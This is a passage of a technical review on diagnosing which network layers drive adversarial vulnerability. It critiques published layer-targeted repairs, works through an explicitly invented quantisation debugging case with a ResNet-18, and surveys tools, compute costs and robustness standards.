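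Their last experiment compares a deliberate attack with random tokens put in the same positions. The attack, based on a method called HotFlip, uses gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for a token and keeps the one that raises the loss most. With 30% of positions selected, the loss in the smallest GPT-2 was 11.03 under attack and 8.52 with random tokens, and the attack was also stronger in the other five models. In the smallest GPT-2, it also reduced CKA more. Profiles measured with typos, like those of Labiosa and colleagues, may therefore not hold for words chosen by an attacker.

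Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, did use adversarial text to study the parts of a model. Their main subject is compression, but they ran this analysis on uncompressed LLaMA-2 models and versions fine-tuned for maths or programming. For each component i with activations hᵢ, they calculated

aᵢ = ‖(∂ℓ/∂hᵢ) hᵢ‖,

where ℓ is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the component's activations were set to zero. A component's attribution sensitivity is the absolute difference between its aᵢ on clean text and on adversarial text.

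The embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of activations, had the highest average sensitivity in all eight models. In the 7-billion-weight chat model, it averaged 0.273, and the next most sensitive component averaged 0.061. Most of the embedding layer's average comes from one of the three tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, on which it scored 0.721. It scored below 0.06 on the other two. Asante and colleagues write that the embedding layer was the most sensitive on every task, but by their own figures, another component was the most sensitive in five of the 24 combinations of model and task.

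This ranking doesn't show whether early or late layers are responsible, because it gives each type of component a single score across all depths. The change in the embedding layer is also unsurprising, since the attack replaces its input words. And the score can miss a harmful change, because it ignores the sign of a component's effect. If removing a component would raise the loss by 0.5 on clean text and lower it by 0.5 on adversarial text, the component has gone from helping to hurting, but its attribution sensitivity is zero.

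## Do repairs aimed at flagged layers work?

In language models, adapters helped little at any depth, whether or not the diagnostics had flagged the layer. Several teams used a layer score to choose what to repair in smaller classifiers and report better results. Such a result supports the score only if the same repair works less well at other layers, and the repair is useful only if the gain remains when an attacker targets the repaired network.

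Suppose a training penalty on a network's flagged layer raises robust accuracy from 40% to 45%. If the same penalty on a randomly chosen layer raises it to 44%, the diagnostic contributed only about one point of the five-point gain. If an adaptive attack then lowers both repaired networks to 40%, neither repair worked. A penalty strength that suits one layer may be too strong for another, so for a fair comparison the experimenter should tune it separately for each layer, using images excluded from the final test.

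### Penalising drift at the flagged layer

Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, add a penalty to adversarial training for relative error at the layers their toolkit flags. They attack each training input x as in ordinary adversarial training to get x′, then adjust the weights to minimise

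L(f(x′), y) + Σ γₖ rₖ,

where the sum runs over the flagged layers, rₖ is the relative error of layer k, and the constant γₖ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if the loss on an attacked image is 0.9, the flagged layer's relative error is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the total is 1.2. Training can lower this total by classifying the image better or by making the drift smaller relative to the clean activations.

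Training can also lower the penalty without making the network more robust. Adding a large positive constant to a layer's activations reduces their relative error, but batch normalisation immediately after the layer would subtract the constant and leave every prediction unchanged. Only accuracy under attack can therefore show whether Khalooei and colleagues' method worked, although they present the very low relative error at a penalised layer as a sign that it did.

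Their most useful experiment is on the Moon data, which consists of two interleaved half-circles. The network has three hidden layers, numbered 0 to 2, and an output layer. The toolkit flagged layer 2, but the researchers also tried the penalty on layers 0 and 1, with four kinds of adversarial training. Their score is the sum of the accuracy percentages under FGSM at six budgets from 0 to 0.5, so the maximum is 600.

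| Adversarial training | No penalty | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 486.28 | 476.11 | 478.84 | 498.52 |
| FGSM with random starts | 479.13 | 464.51 | 465.42 | 493.75 |
| PGD | 460.46 | 464.89 | 459.07 | 473.36 |
| TRADES | 477.51 | 461.79 | 464.09 | 505.83 |

Penalising the flagged layer gave the best result in every row, and penalising another layer usually did worse than no penalty. The largest gain, with TRADES, was 28.32, or about 4.7 percentage points per budget. This is good evidence that the choice of layer mattered in this network.

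The experiment doesn't show that relative error is a good way to choose which layer to penalise, because the layer it flagged, layer 2, is also the last hidden layer. Always penalising the last hidden layer would have led to the same choice without any measurement. Testing a second network whose flagged layer is not the last hidden one would distinguish between the two selection rules. The data are also a poor test of defences, because a network without any adversarial training scored 466.17, higher than the PGD-trained network without the penalty.

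Khalooei and colleagues report no image results with the penalty on an unflagged layer. On handwritten digits, penalising layer 0 raised the summed score from 497.99 to 541.73. All of that gain came from budgets of 0.4 and 0.5, both above the training budget of 0.3. At the four smaller budgets, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

The result at 0.5 also shows how weak the test was. The network with the penalty still classified 55.52% of the digits correctly. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Any classifier would then give every image the same answer and get only about 10% right. FGSM must therefore have missed successful attacks on more than 40% of the images.

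On CIFAR-10, the paper reports improvements of 8.52% for VGG-19 and 7.55% for WideResNet. These figures are also sums, this time over five budgets:

| Network | ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, no penalty | 83.68 | 74.69 | 72.21 | 50.04 | 41.45 | 322.07 |
| VGG-19, layer 1 penalised | 83.55 | 75.32 | 73.35 | 52.36 | 46.01 | 330.59 |
| WideResNet, no penalty | 82.60 | 50.12 | 47.11 | 41.46 | 40.01 | 261.30 |
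| WideResNet, layer 1 penalised | 81.81 | 53.21 | 48.17 | 43.01 | 42.65 | 268.85 |

The average gain is therefore about 1.7 points for VGG-19 and 1.5 for WideResNet. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255, each network gained about 1.1 points.

All of these figures come from FGSM, although the researchers trained the networks with the stronger, self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. An undefended VGG-19 kept 43.91% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.03, while undefended networks usually have almost none under stronger attacks. The WideResNet without the penalty lost 32 points as the budget rose from 0 to 0.01, but only another 10 as it rose to 0.2. FGSM's single long step was probably overshooting, and a gain of one or two points could easily disappear under a better attack.

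### LARAR and its learned penalty weights

Nasir and colleagues use the same ratio in LARAR (Layer-wise Adversarial Robustness using Adaptive Regularization), their training method for detecting malicious network traffic. Instead of flagging a layer, LARAR penalises both hidden layers and learns how much weight to give each. It adds this term to the loss:

0.3 · (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the layers' vulnerability scores and the weights w₁ and w₂ start at 1. LARAR also trains a small extra classifier on each hidden layer. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network and with a baseline that used adversarial training but had no layer scores:

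| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Attacks made on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Baseline | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

LARAR beat the baseline by about four points under each attack, but the layer penalty can't have worked as intended. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to reduce the loss, and because the scores are always positive, lowering either weight always reduces it. Both weights therefore kept falling past zero, reaching −19.286 and −19.122 respectively after 20 epochs.

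Because the weights were negative, the penalty term rewarded drift at both layers. By the end of training, raising the first layer's vulnerability score by 0.01 would have lowered the loss by about 0.058.

Judging by the published settings, this reversal probably came early. Adam, the training algorithm, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight whose gradient is always positive falls by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at every step. With 65,865 training samples in batches of 64, an epoch has about 1,030 steps. At that rate, the weights would reach zero near the end of the first epoch and about −19.6 by the 20th, close to the reported values.

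Because of Adam's scaling, the two weights fell at a rate that hardly depended on the size of the score, which also explains why they ended only 0.164 apart. The more vulnerable layer had the larger reward for drift, although Nasir and colleagues interpret the small difference as proof that training regularised that layer more strongly.

Requiring the weights to stay positive wouldn't fix the method, because training would push both of them to zero. If their sum were also fixed, training would move all the weight to the layer with the lower score, which is the opposite of the aim. A simple alternative would be to set each weight in proportion to its layer's measured score and leave it fixed during training.

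In a separate test, adding the layer penalty to the baseline raised accuracy under PGD by 2.2 points, and adding the extra classifiers raised it by 1.3. If the weights also became negative in that test, something other than reduced drift must explain the 2.2-point gain. It could be chance variation between training runs, or a side effect that made the network harder to fool with PGD.

The PGD attack was too weak for a conclusive test. Both adversarially trained networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, although a well-run PGD attack should be stronger. Its ten steps were so small that together they could move each input value by only a third of the perturbation budget from its random starting point. Even so, LARAR did worse than random guessing under every attack.

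### Resetting activations while the network runs

A repair can also correct the activations as each input passes through the network, without changing the weights. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) first records which neurons are active, and how strongly, on clean and attacked inputs. It then trains a second network to tell the two kinds of record apart, and uses an explanation method to find the neurons that the second network's decisions depend on most.

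The repair zeroes the outputs of neurons that are active only under attack and moves those of other selected neurons towards their typical values on clean inputs. For example, if a neuron usually outputs 2 on clean images but 5 on the current one, the repair can replace the 5 with 2. The researchers try the possible changes within a layer and keep those that raise accuracy under attack by more than they lower accuracy on clean inputs.

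They report that changing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 percentage points on average, which is higher than the average in their own tables. For each network, the table below shows the gain from the best single layer for each attack, averaged over the attacks tested. The image networks were tested against six attacks and the malware detectors against one each.

| Network | Gain from the best single layer (points) | Gain from all layers (points) |
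|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 38.8 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 16.3 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| Malware detector using program behaviour | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Malware detector using file contents | 77.1 | 84.3 |
| Average | 39.6 | 44.4 |

Repairing one layer therefore gains about 40 points on average, which is still large. A single repaired layer can seemingly provide most of the benefit of repairing every layer.

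Unlike most studies, Ben Hmida and colleagues tried repairing every layer in turn. They conclude that repairs to early layers help most. This is true of the three fully connected networks, where the first layer was usually the best. In ResNet-18, however, the average gain was 27 points for block 2 and 20 for block 3, compared with 8 for the first convolution and 6 for block 4. Gowda and colleagues also found blocks 2 and 3 the best to retrain, but the two studies' repairs are so different that this may be a coincidence.

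The diagnostic selects neurons within each layer, so comparing layers in this way doesn't test it. The missing control is to reset the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. If that helped nearly as much, the records and the second network would be unnecessary.

Some of the gains may also not reflect correct classification. Under one attack, repairing any of the last four parts of ResNet-18 raised accuracy from 0.79% to exactly 9.99%, which is about what a network scores by giving every image the same label.

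How well a repair works also depends on the attack researchers used to design it. In the digit network, a repair based on FGSM raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 73.84%, but one based on the self-adjusting version of PGD raised it only to 6.19%. An attacker can choose the attack after the repair is in place, so the lowest score matters most. The FGSM-based repair's lowest accuracy was 40.51%, under Square Attack, compared with 38.43% for the original network under the same attack.

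None of the six image attacks takes the repair into account. For ResNet-18, the researchers apply the repair only when a separate detector classifies the image as adversarial. If an attacker evades the detector, the original network processes the image, and that network had 7.15% accuracy under PGD in the layer-by-layer tests. An adaptive attack would have to target the detector and the repaired network together.

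The largest gain, from 0.05% to 77.16% for the second malware detector, has a further weakness. The attack adds features to a malicious file only until the detector labels it harmless, so the resulting files are probably just on the harmless side of the threshold. If the detector calls a file malicious at a score of 0.50 or more, and the attack stops at 0.49, any change that raises all scores by 0.02 would catch the file. An attacker who continued slightly further would get past the detector again. Unless the researchers attacked the repaired detector afresh, this could explain much of the gain. A good control would be to lower the original detector's threshold until its accuracy on clean files matched the repaired detector's.

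### Fine-tuning the least critical layer

*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a layer score for a different purpose. Its method, RiFT, is meant to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training without reducing robustness. The score is used to find the layer that can be changed with the least risk to robustness.

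The score for layer k measures how much damage a small change to its weights θₖ could do:

max R(θ + Δ) − R(θ),  where ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖θₖ‖.

Here R is the network's average loss under attack, and Δ is a change to the weights of layer k only. Δ scales with the layer's weights, like the random weight noise described earlier, but it is the most harmful change of its size.

In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one convolution in block 2 raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.86 points. The worst change to a convolution in block 4 raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered that accuracy by 53.03 points, almost to zero. A change that destructive would probably ruin accuracy on clean images too, so the score doesn't show that the block 4 layer has a special role in robustness.

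RiFT fine-tunes only the layer with the lowest score, using clean images. This produces a second set of weights, and the researchers then mix the two sets:

(1 − α) · original weights + α · fine-tuned weights.

They choose the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering accuracy under attack by more than 0.1 points. Across three architectures and three datasets, clean accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.53 points, and accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur rose by 0.56 to 2.16 points. Clean accuracy rose less after some other kinds of adversarial training, for example by 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 after TRADES.

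Zhu and colleagues prove that the score limits how much fine-tuning can increase the loss under attack, but the proof assumes that fine-tuning stays within the 10% limit, which they don't enforce. They also compute the score by searching for the worst weight change while keeping the attacked images fixed. A real attacker could adapt the images to the new weights, so the computed score can be too low. Because of these two gaps, only an experiment can show whether the chosen layer is safe to change.

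They ran that experiment on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean | Corrupted | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical | 83.41% | 75.61% | 52.47% |
| Most critical | 83.36% | 75.42% | 52.48% |
| Last | 83.35% | 75.16% | 52.75% |
| All | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by about two points, whichever layers were fine-tuned. The choice of layer affected only robustness, which was about a point higher after fine-tuning the least critical layer than after fine-tuning the others.

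Even that point is uncertain, because the comparison may be unfair. The figures for the least critical layer are identical to RiFT's final results, for which the researchers had already chosen α to preserve robustness. The comparison is unfair if the other rows show the fine-tuned weights without this step. The third row makes this more likely, because fine-tuning one more uncritical layer lowered accuracy under PGD as much as fine-tuning the most critical one. Zhu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that scores measured one layer at a time can't predict the effect of changing two together.

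In tests with different values of α, only fine-tuning the least critical layer preserved robustness on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, though, fine-tuning the most critical layer could improve both clean and robust accuracy. Fine-tuning the least critical layer still gave the highest clean accuracy among the settings that preserved robustness.

All of these tests use PGD with only ten steps. The researchers also used test accuracy to decide which weights to keep, so small gains look more reliable than they are. The gain of about two points in clean accuracy is probably real, but confirming a one-point advantage in robustness would require a stronger attack and a separate set of images for choosing α.

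Unlike RiFT, CLAT (2024) adversarially fine-tunes the most critical layers and freezes the rest. Both approaches can be right because they train on different images. Training on clean images can undo robustness, so RiFT applies it only to the layers where the least damage is expected. CLAT trains on attacked images to increase robustness, so it makes sense to focus on the layers thought to limit robustness.

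A fair comparison of the two ideas would use critical and uncritical layers of similar size and fine-tune each once on clean images and once on attacked ones. RiFT's experiments include only the fine-tuning on clean images. For attacked images, the important control is adversarial fine-tuning of equally large layers scored as uncritical.

### What strong attacks and controls leave standing

| Work | How it scores layers or neurons | Repair | Attacks in testing | Other layers tried |
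|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalooei and colleagues, Moon | Relative error | Penalty during training | FGSM | Yes, two |
| Khalooei and colleagues, images | Relative error | Penalty during training | FGSM | No |
| Nasir and colleagues | Relative error | Penalty with learned weights | FGSM, short PGD, transferred attacks | No, both layers penalised |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues | Clean and attacked activations | Activations reset as the network runs | Six image attacks, two malware attacks | Yes, all |
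| Zhu and colleagues | Worst-case weight change | Clean fine-tuning | PGD with ten steps | Yes |

None of the robustness results in the table has yet survived both an adaptive attack and a matched control. The Moon experiment has the clearest control but uses a toy dataset and a one-step attack. The penalty's gains on images have neither safeguard, and LARAR's results don't support targeting vulnerable layers, because its penalty ended up rewarding drift. DeepProv's gains are much larger but also the most vulnerable to an adaptive attack, because the attacks used to test it never targeted the repair.

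RiFT's improvement on clean images doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, but it also depends little on the choice of layer. A proper test of the claim that the least critical layer is the safest to change would need only a few short fine-tuning runs, with α chosen the same way for every layer, followed by AutoAttack on the resulting networks.

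## Using layer diagnostics to assess and debug a network

The repairs in the previous section are hard to judge mainly because their designers used weak attacks or left out a comparison. Anyone debugging a network can avoid both problems by working in this order:

1. Measure robust accuracy with strong attacks.
2. Record each layer's activations on clean images, attacked images, and images with random perturbations of the same size.
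3. Compute two layer measures that fail in different ways.
4. Repeat the measurements with other random seeds.
5. Name the layer that seems responsible, and write down what result would prove this wrong.
6. Change that layer, change others for comparison, and attack the network again each time.
7. Attack the final repair with full knowledge of it, and check clean accuracy.

The following case and its results are invented. A team has an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and needs it to fit on a small device. The team rounds every weight from 32 bits to 4, which shrinks the weights from about 44.7 to 5.6 megabytes, and leaves the activations at full precision. The compressed network withstands fewer attacks, and the team wants to know why. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its guide to attacks on machine learning that reduced precision can amplify errors and make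 a network less robust.

### Confirming the loss

If a flaw in the test causes the drop in robust accuracy, the drop can't be traced to any part of the network. Compression can create such a flaw, because rounding the activations would mask the gradients used to craft attacks. Rounding only the weights leaves the gradients usable, but the team also tests each network on images made to fool the other network. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

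The team uses half of the 10,000 test images for diagnosis and saves the rest for the end. On the first half, the results are:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack and transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Compressed | 82.5% | 44.1% | 43.0% |

The compressed network's robust accuracy is 7.0 points lower than the original's, and AutoAttack alone revealed 6.1 of those points. The team counted 450 images on which only the original withstands the attacks and 100 on which only the compressed network does. These counts give the difference a standard error of about 0.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the loss.

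The attack should also resemble those the network will face in use. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples for which the detector's output was uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimised perturbations. A layer profile based on PGD might point to the wrong layer in that detector.

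### Comparing the two profiles

Both networks should receive the same perturbed images, because otherwise a difference between their profiles could come from the attacks. The team therefore runs 20 steps of PGD on the average of the two networks' losses. For the random perturbations, it randomizes the sign of each pixel's change in each attack. This keeps the perturbation's size the same in any norm, except where a flipped change would push a pixel past black or white.

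The team then computes relative error, which is sensitive to constants added to a layer's activations, and CKA, which is sensitive to a few extreme images. If a layer stands out on both measures, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either. The agreement is only modest evidence, though, because both measures use the same activations.

| Measured after | Relative error, original | Relative error, compressed | CKA, original | CKA, compressed |
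|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Block 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Block 3 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Block 4 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The networks' error profiles diverge at block 3, which multiplies the relative error by 2.5 in the compressed network and by 1.6 in the original. Block 4 multiplies it by 1.7 in the compressed network and by 1.9 in the original. The gap between the networks is widest after block 4, but most of it is already present in that block's input.

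Under the random perturbations, the relative error after block 3 is 0.04 in the compressed network and 0.03 in the original. The rounding seems to have increased block 3's sensitivity to the attack's direction more than its sensitivity to noise in general. If the gap had been as large under random perturbations as under the attack, the team would have suspected a general loss of precision or a change in the size of the clean activations.

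Repeating the measurement with new attack seeds and new images shows whether the profile is a stable property of this network. Khalooei and colleagues save computing time by measuring far fewer images than their training set contains. Measuring a second sample takes little computation and helps check whether so few images are enough. Repeating the measurement on newly trained and compressed networks shows whether the same compression usually damages the same block.

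The team repeats the attack with five seeds, and block 3's factor in the compressed network stays between 2.4 and 2.5. The team also trains and compresses two new networks, where the factor is 2.1 and 2.8, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 in the uncompressed originals. If the new networks had differed from their originals at other blocks instead, the team could still have repaired the first network, but it could not have recommended the same repair for others.

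### Testing the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that rounding block 3 causes more of the loss than rounding any other block. Before testing it, the team writes down a prediction that restoring block 3's original weights will recover at least half of the 7.0 points lost, and more than restoring any other block. Without a prediction, almost any gain could look like confirmation. A draft ISO/IEC standard on testing neural networks (2025) also requires assessors to set the pass threshold before the test.

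The team restores one block at a time and generates new adversarial images for each resulting network, since images made to attack the compressed network may not be the worst case for the new one. As a control, the team also restores the same number of weights as block 3 contains, chosen at random from the whole network.

| Weights restored | Share of all weights | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
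| None | 0% | 82.5% | 43.0% |
| Block 1 | 1.3% | 82.6% | 43.3% |
| Block 2 | 4.7% | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Block 3 | 18.8% | 83.1% | 47.2% |
| Block 4 | 75.1% | 83.2% | 44.1% |
| Random weights | 18.8% | 82.8% | 43.9% |
| All | 100% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

Restoring block 3 recovers 4.2 points, or 60% of the loss. Block 4 has four times as many weights, but restoring it recovers only 1.1 points, so the number of weights doesn't explain the result.

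The team also runs the reverse test, rounding only block 3 of the original network, and robust accuracy falls from 50.0% to 46.1%. This test can reveal an interaction that the first one misses. If the loss occurred only when blocks 3 and 4 were both rounded, restoring either block would remove it, but rounding either alone would not cause it.

Other results would have refuted the hypothesis:

| Robust accuracy with block 3 restored | With block 4 restored | With random weights restored | Conclusion |
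|---|---|---|---|
| 43.5% | 47.0% | 44.0% | The extra drift at block 3 does little harm, and block 4 causes most of the loss |
| 44.5% | 44.6% | 44.4% | The loss is spread over the network |
| 47.2% | 47.5% | 47.0% | Restoring any large set of weights helps |

In all three cases, the profiles could have been exactly the same as before. Only the intervention distinguishes them.

Activation patching would be a worse test here. If the team copied the original network's activations after block 3 into the compressed network, using the same attacked image, it would undo the effects of rounding in block 3 and every earlier block, so the test could not isolate block 3's contribution.

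Patching is more useful in language models, but a layer's rescue rate means little without controls. Labiosa and colleagues used two in Qwen2.5-14B: replacing the activations at all layers, which rescued 85.0% of the answers, and random noise, which rescued 20.5%. Replacing the activations in the deepest third of the layers rescued 42.3%, which is only about a third of the way from the noise level to the maximum.

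### Choosing and attacking the repair

Storing block 3 at 32 bits would increase the compressed network from 5.6 to 12.9 megabytes, so the team tries 8 bits instead. This brings the total to 6.6 megabytes and gives 46.8% robust accuracy on the diagnostic images. Using the same extra megabyte for a quarter of block 4's weights gives 43.5%, so the space is better used on block 3.

For the final test, the team uses the 5,000 images it set aside. The attacker now knows all three networks. The team runs AutoAttack on each network, tests it on images made against the other two, and runs a longer PGD attack that starts from perturbations that fooled those two.

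| Network | Size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7 MB | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| Compressed | 5.6 MB | 82.4% | 42.8% |
| Compressed, block 3 at 8 bits | 6.6 MB | 82.9% | 46.1% |

The repair recovers 3.3 of the 6.8 points lost. NIST recommends judging a defence on accuracy and robustness together, because improving one often reduces the other. This repair improves both, and its only drawback is the extra megabyte.

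The team has explained about half of the damage from compression. It has not found the source of the original network's vulnerability, since that network still fails on about half of the images. Given the experiments on language models, the team could not have assumed that an adapter would help if it had flagged block 3 in the original network and trained one there.

### Software

Layer diagnostics require software to attack the network, record or replace activations, and compute the layer measures. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a Python library with a wide range of attacks, including attacks on training data and privacy. Foolbox focuses on attacks that alter inputs and can test several perturbation budgets in one call. AutoAttack has its own package.

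Using one of these libraries does not guarantee that the settings suit the question. For example, the documentation of the *robustness package* shows a PGD attack that tries to make a ten-class network output a chosen wrong class. The code picks the target class by adding a random whole number from 0 to 8 to the true label. In about one case in nine, the number is 0, so the target is the correct class and the attack helps the network. This is harmless in a demonstration, but reusing the code to measure robust accuracy would give a figure that is too high.

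For recording activations, PyTorch provides hooks. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a layer produces its output. The function can save the output, or return different values for the network to use instead, so the same mechanism serves for both recording and patching. Two details often cause errors in a ResNet:

- Some ReLUs overwrite their input to save memory, so the hook must save a copy. Otherwise, the values recorded for the preceding layer can change after the hook has run.
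- The common PyTorch version of ResNet-18 uses the same ReLU object twice in each residual block. A hook on it runs twice per image, and a program that saves one result per layer name keeps only the second.

The network must also be in evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored averages. In training mode, an image's activations depend on the other images in the batch, so part of the measured drift would come from those images.

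Captum, another PyTorch library, estimates how much each input value or internal activation contributed to an output. TransformerLens loads many language models into a common structure with named points for recording and replacing activations. The nnsight library also supports recording and replacing activations, but for PyTorch models in general, and it can run experiments on large models hosted elsewhere. Little software is available for computing the layer measures themselves beyond the small package that Khalooei and colleagues released.

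### Computing time and storage

The strong attacks take most of the computation. Each step of PGD needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as long as three forward passes. Attacking 5,000 images for 20 steps on two networks takes the equivalent of about 600,000 forward passes. Recording the clean, attacked and randomly perturbed images on both networks adds only 30,000. AutoAttack can take up to 8,300 passes per image, or 41.5 million for one network on 5,000 images, although it stops on an image once it finds a successful attack.

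The team ran AutoAttack on ten networks during diagnosis and on three at the end, which took up to 540 million passes in total. The profiles required few additional passes, but they saved little computation because there were only four blocks. The team could have restored each block in turn without measuring any activations, and it needed those runs as controls anyway. A profile saves more in a deep network such as ResNet-152, where restoring each of the 50 residual blocks separately would take up to 2.1 billion passes, and far more if every repair required new training.

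To save compute, a first round can use PGD on 500 images, which takes about 30,000 passes per network. If two networks disagree as often as in this case, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.5 points. That is precise enough to notice block 3's gain of 4.2 points, but not to rank the other blocks.

The storage needed depends on the measure. At the five measuring points, ResNet-18 outputs 188,416 values per image, or about 0.75 megabytes at 32 bits, so saving all 30,000 recordings would take about 23 gigabytes. Relative error doesn't require saving the recordings, because a program can run the clean and perturbed copies together and keep a single number per layer. For CKA, a program can process one layer at a time and keep a table of 5,000 × 5,000 similarities, which takes 100 megabytes and quadruples in size if the number of images doubles.

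Language models need more storage because they produce activations for every token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces about 52 megabytes for a 200-token question at 16 bits. Storing the activations for clean and damaged versions of a thousand questions takes about 105 gigabytes. Averaging over tokens reduces this to about half a gigabyte but loses the detail described earlier. Patching is slow because testing all 32 layers on 100 questions means generating 3,200 complete answers.

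### Standards and documented practice

Official guidance on robustness is mostly about the network's output. In discussing altered inputs, NIST asks researchers to test defences with strong adaptive attacks and to try to break their own proposals. It also advises organisations that deploy compressed models to monitor the models' behaviour continuously. NIST doesn't ask for layer-level evidence in either discussion. Its account of backdoors does cover inner activations. One method it describes, Activation Clustering, groups training examples by their representations so that the altered ones form their own cluster.

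The main international series on the subject is ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) surveys existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers mathematical proofs of robustness and defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Part 3 covers statistical testing and is registered as a final draft for formal approval.

The December 2025 draft of Part 3 measures robustness on the whole network, for example by how far performance drops under noise. Its deployment section comes closest to requiring layer-level evidence. When a developer changes a network's numerical precision, ISO/IEC recommend a statistical check that the network still meets its thresholds. That check must consider, where applicable, the effect of the change on "each operator", meaning each computation, such as a convolution. The draft gives no method for measuring that effect.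 The invented team's table of restored blocks would be relevant evidence, but each block contains several convolutions, so a strict reading might require a finer breakdown.

The same draft lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, alongside FGSM and PGD as a way to introduce adversarial perturbations. It doesn't explain how this would work, and it doesn't require examining layers.

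Documented use of layer-by-layer robustness analysis outside research is hard to find. The public record is almost entirely papers and their code, without detailed accounts from companies or regulators of a layer profile that led to a successful repair. Engineers may well do such work privately, since companies rarely publish their debugging. But practitioners can't yet rely on an established industry procedure or on published figures for how often a flagged layer is the one at fault.
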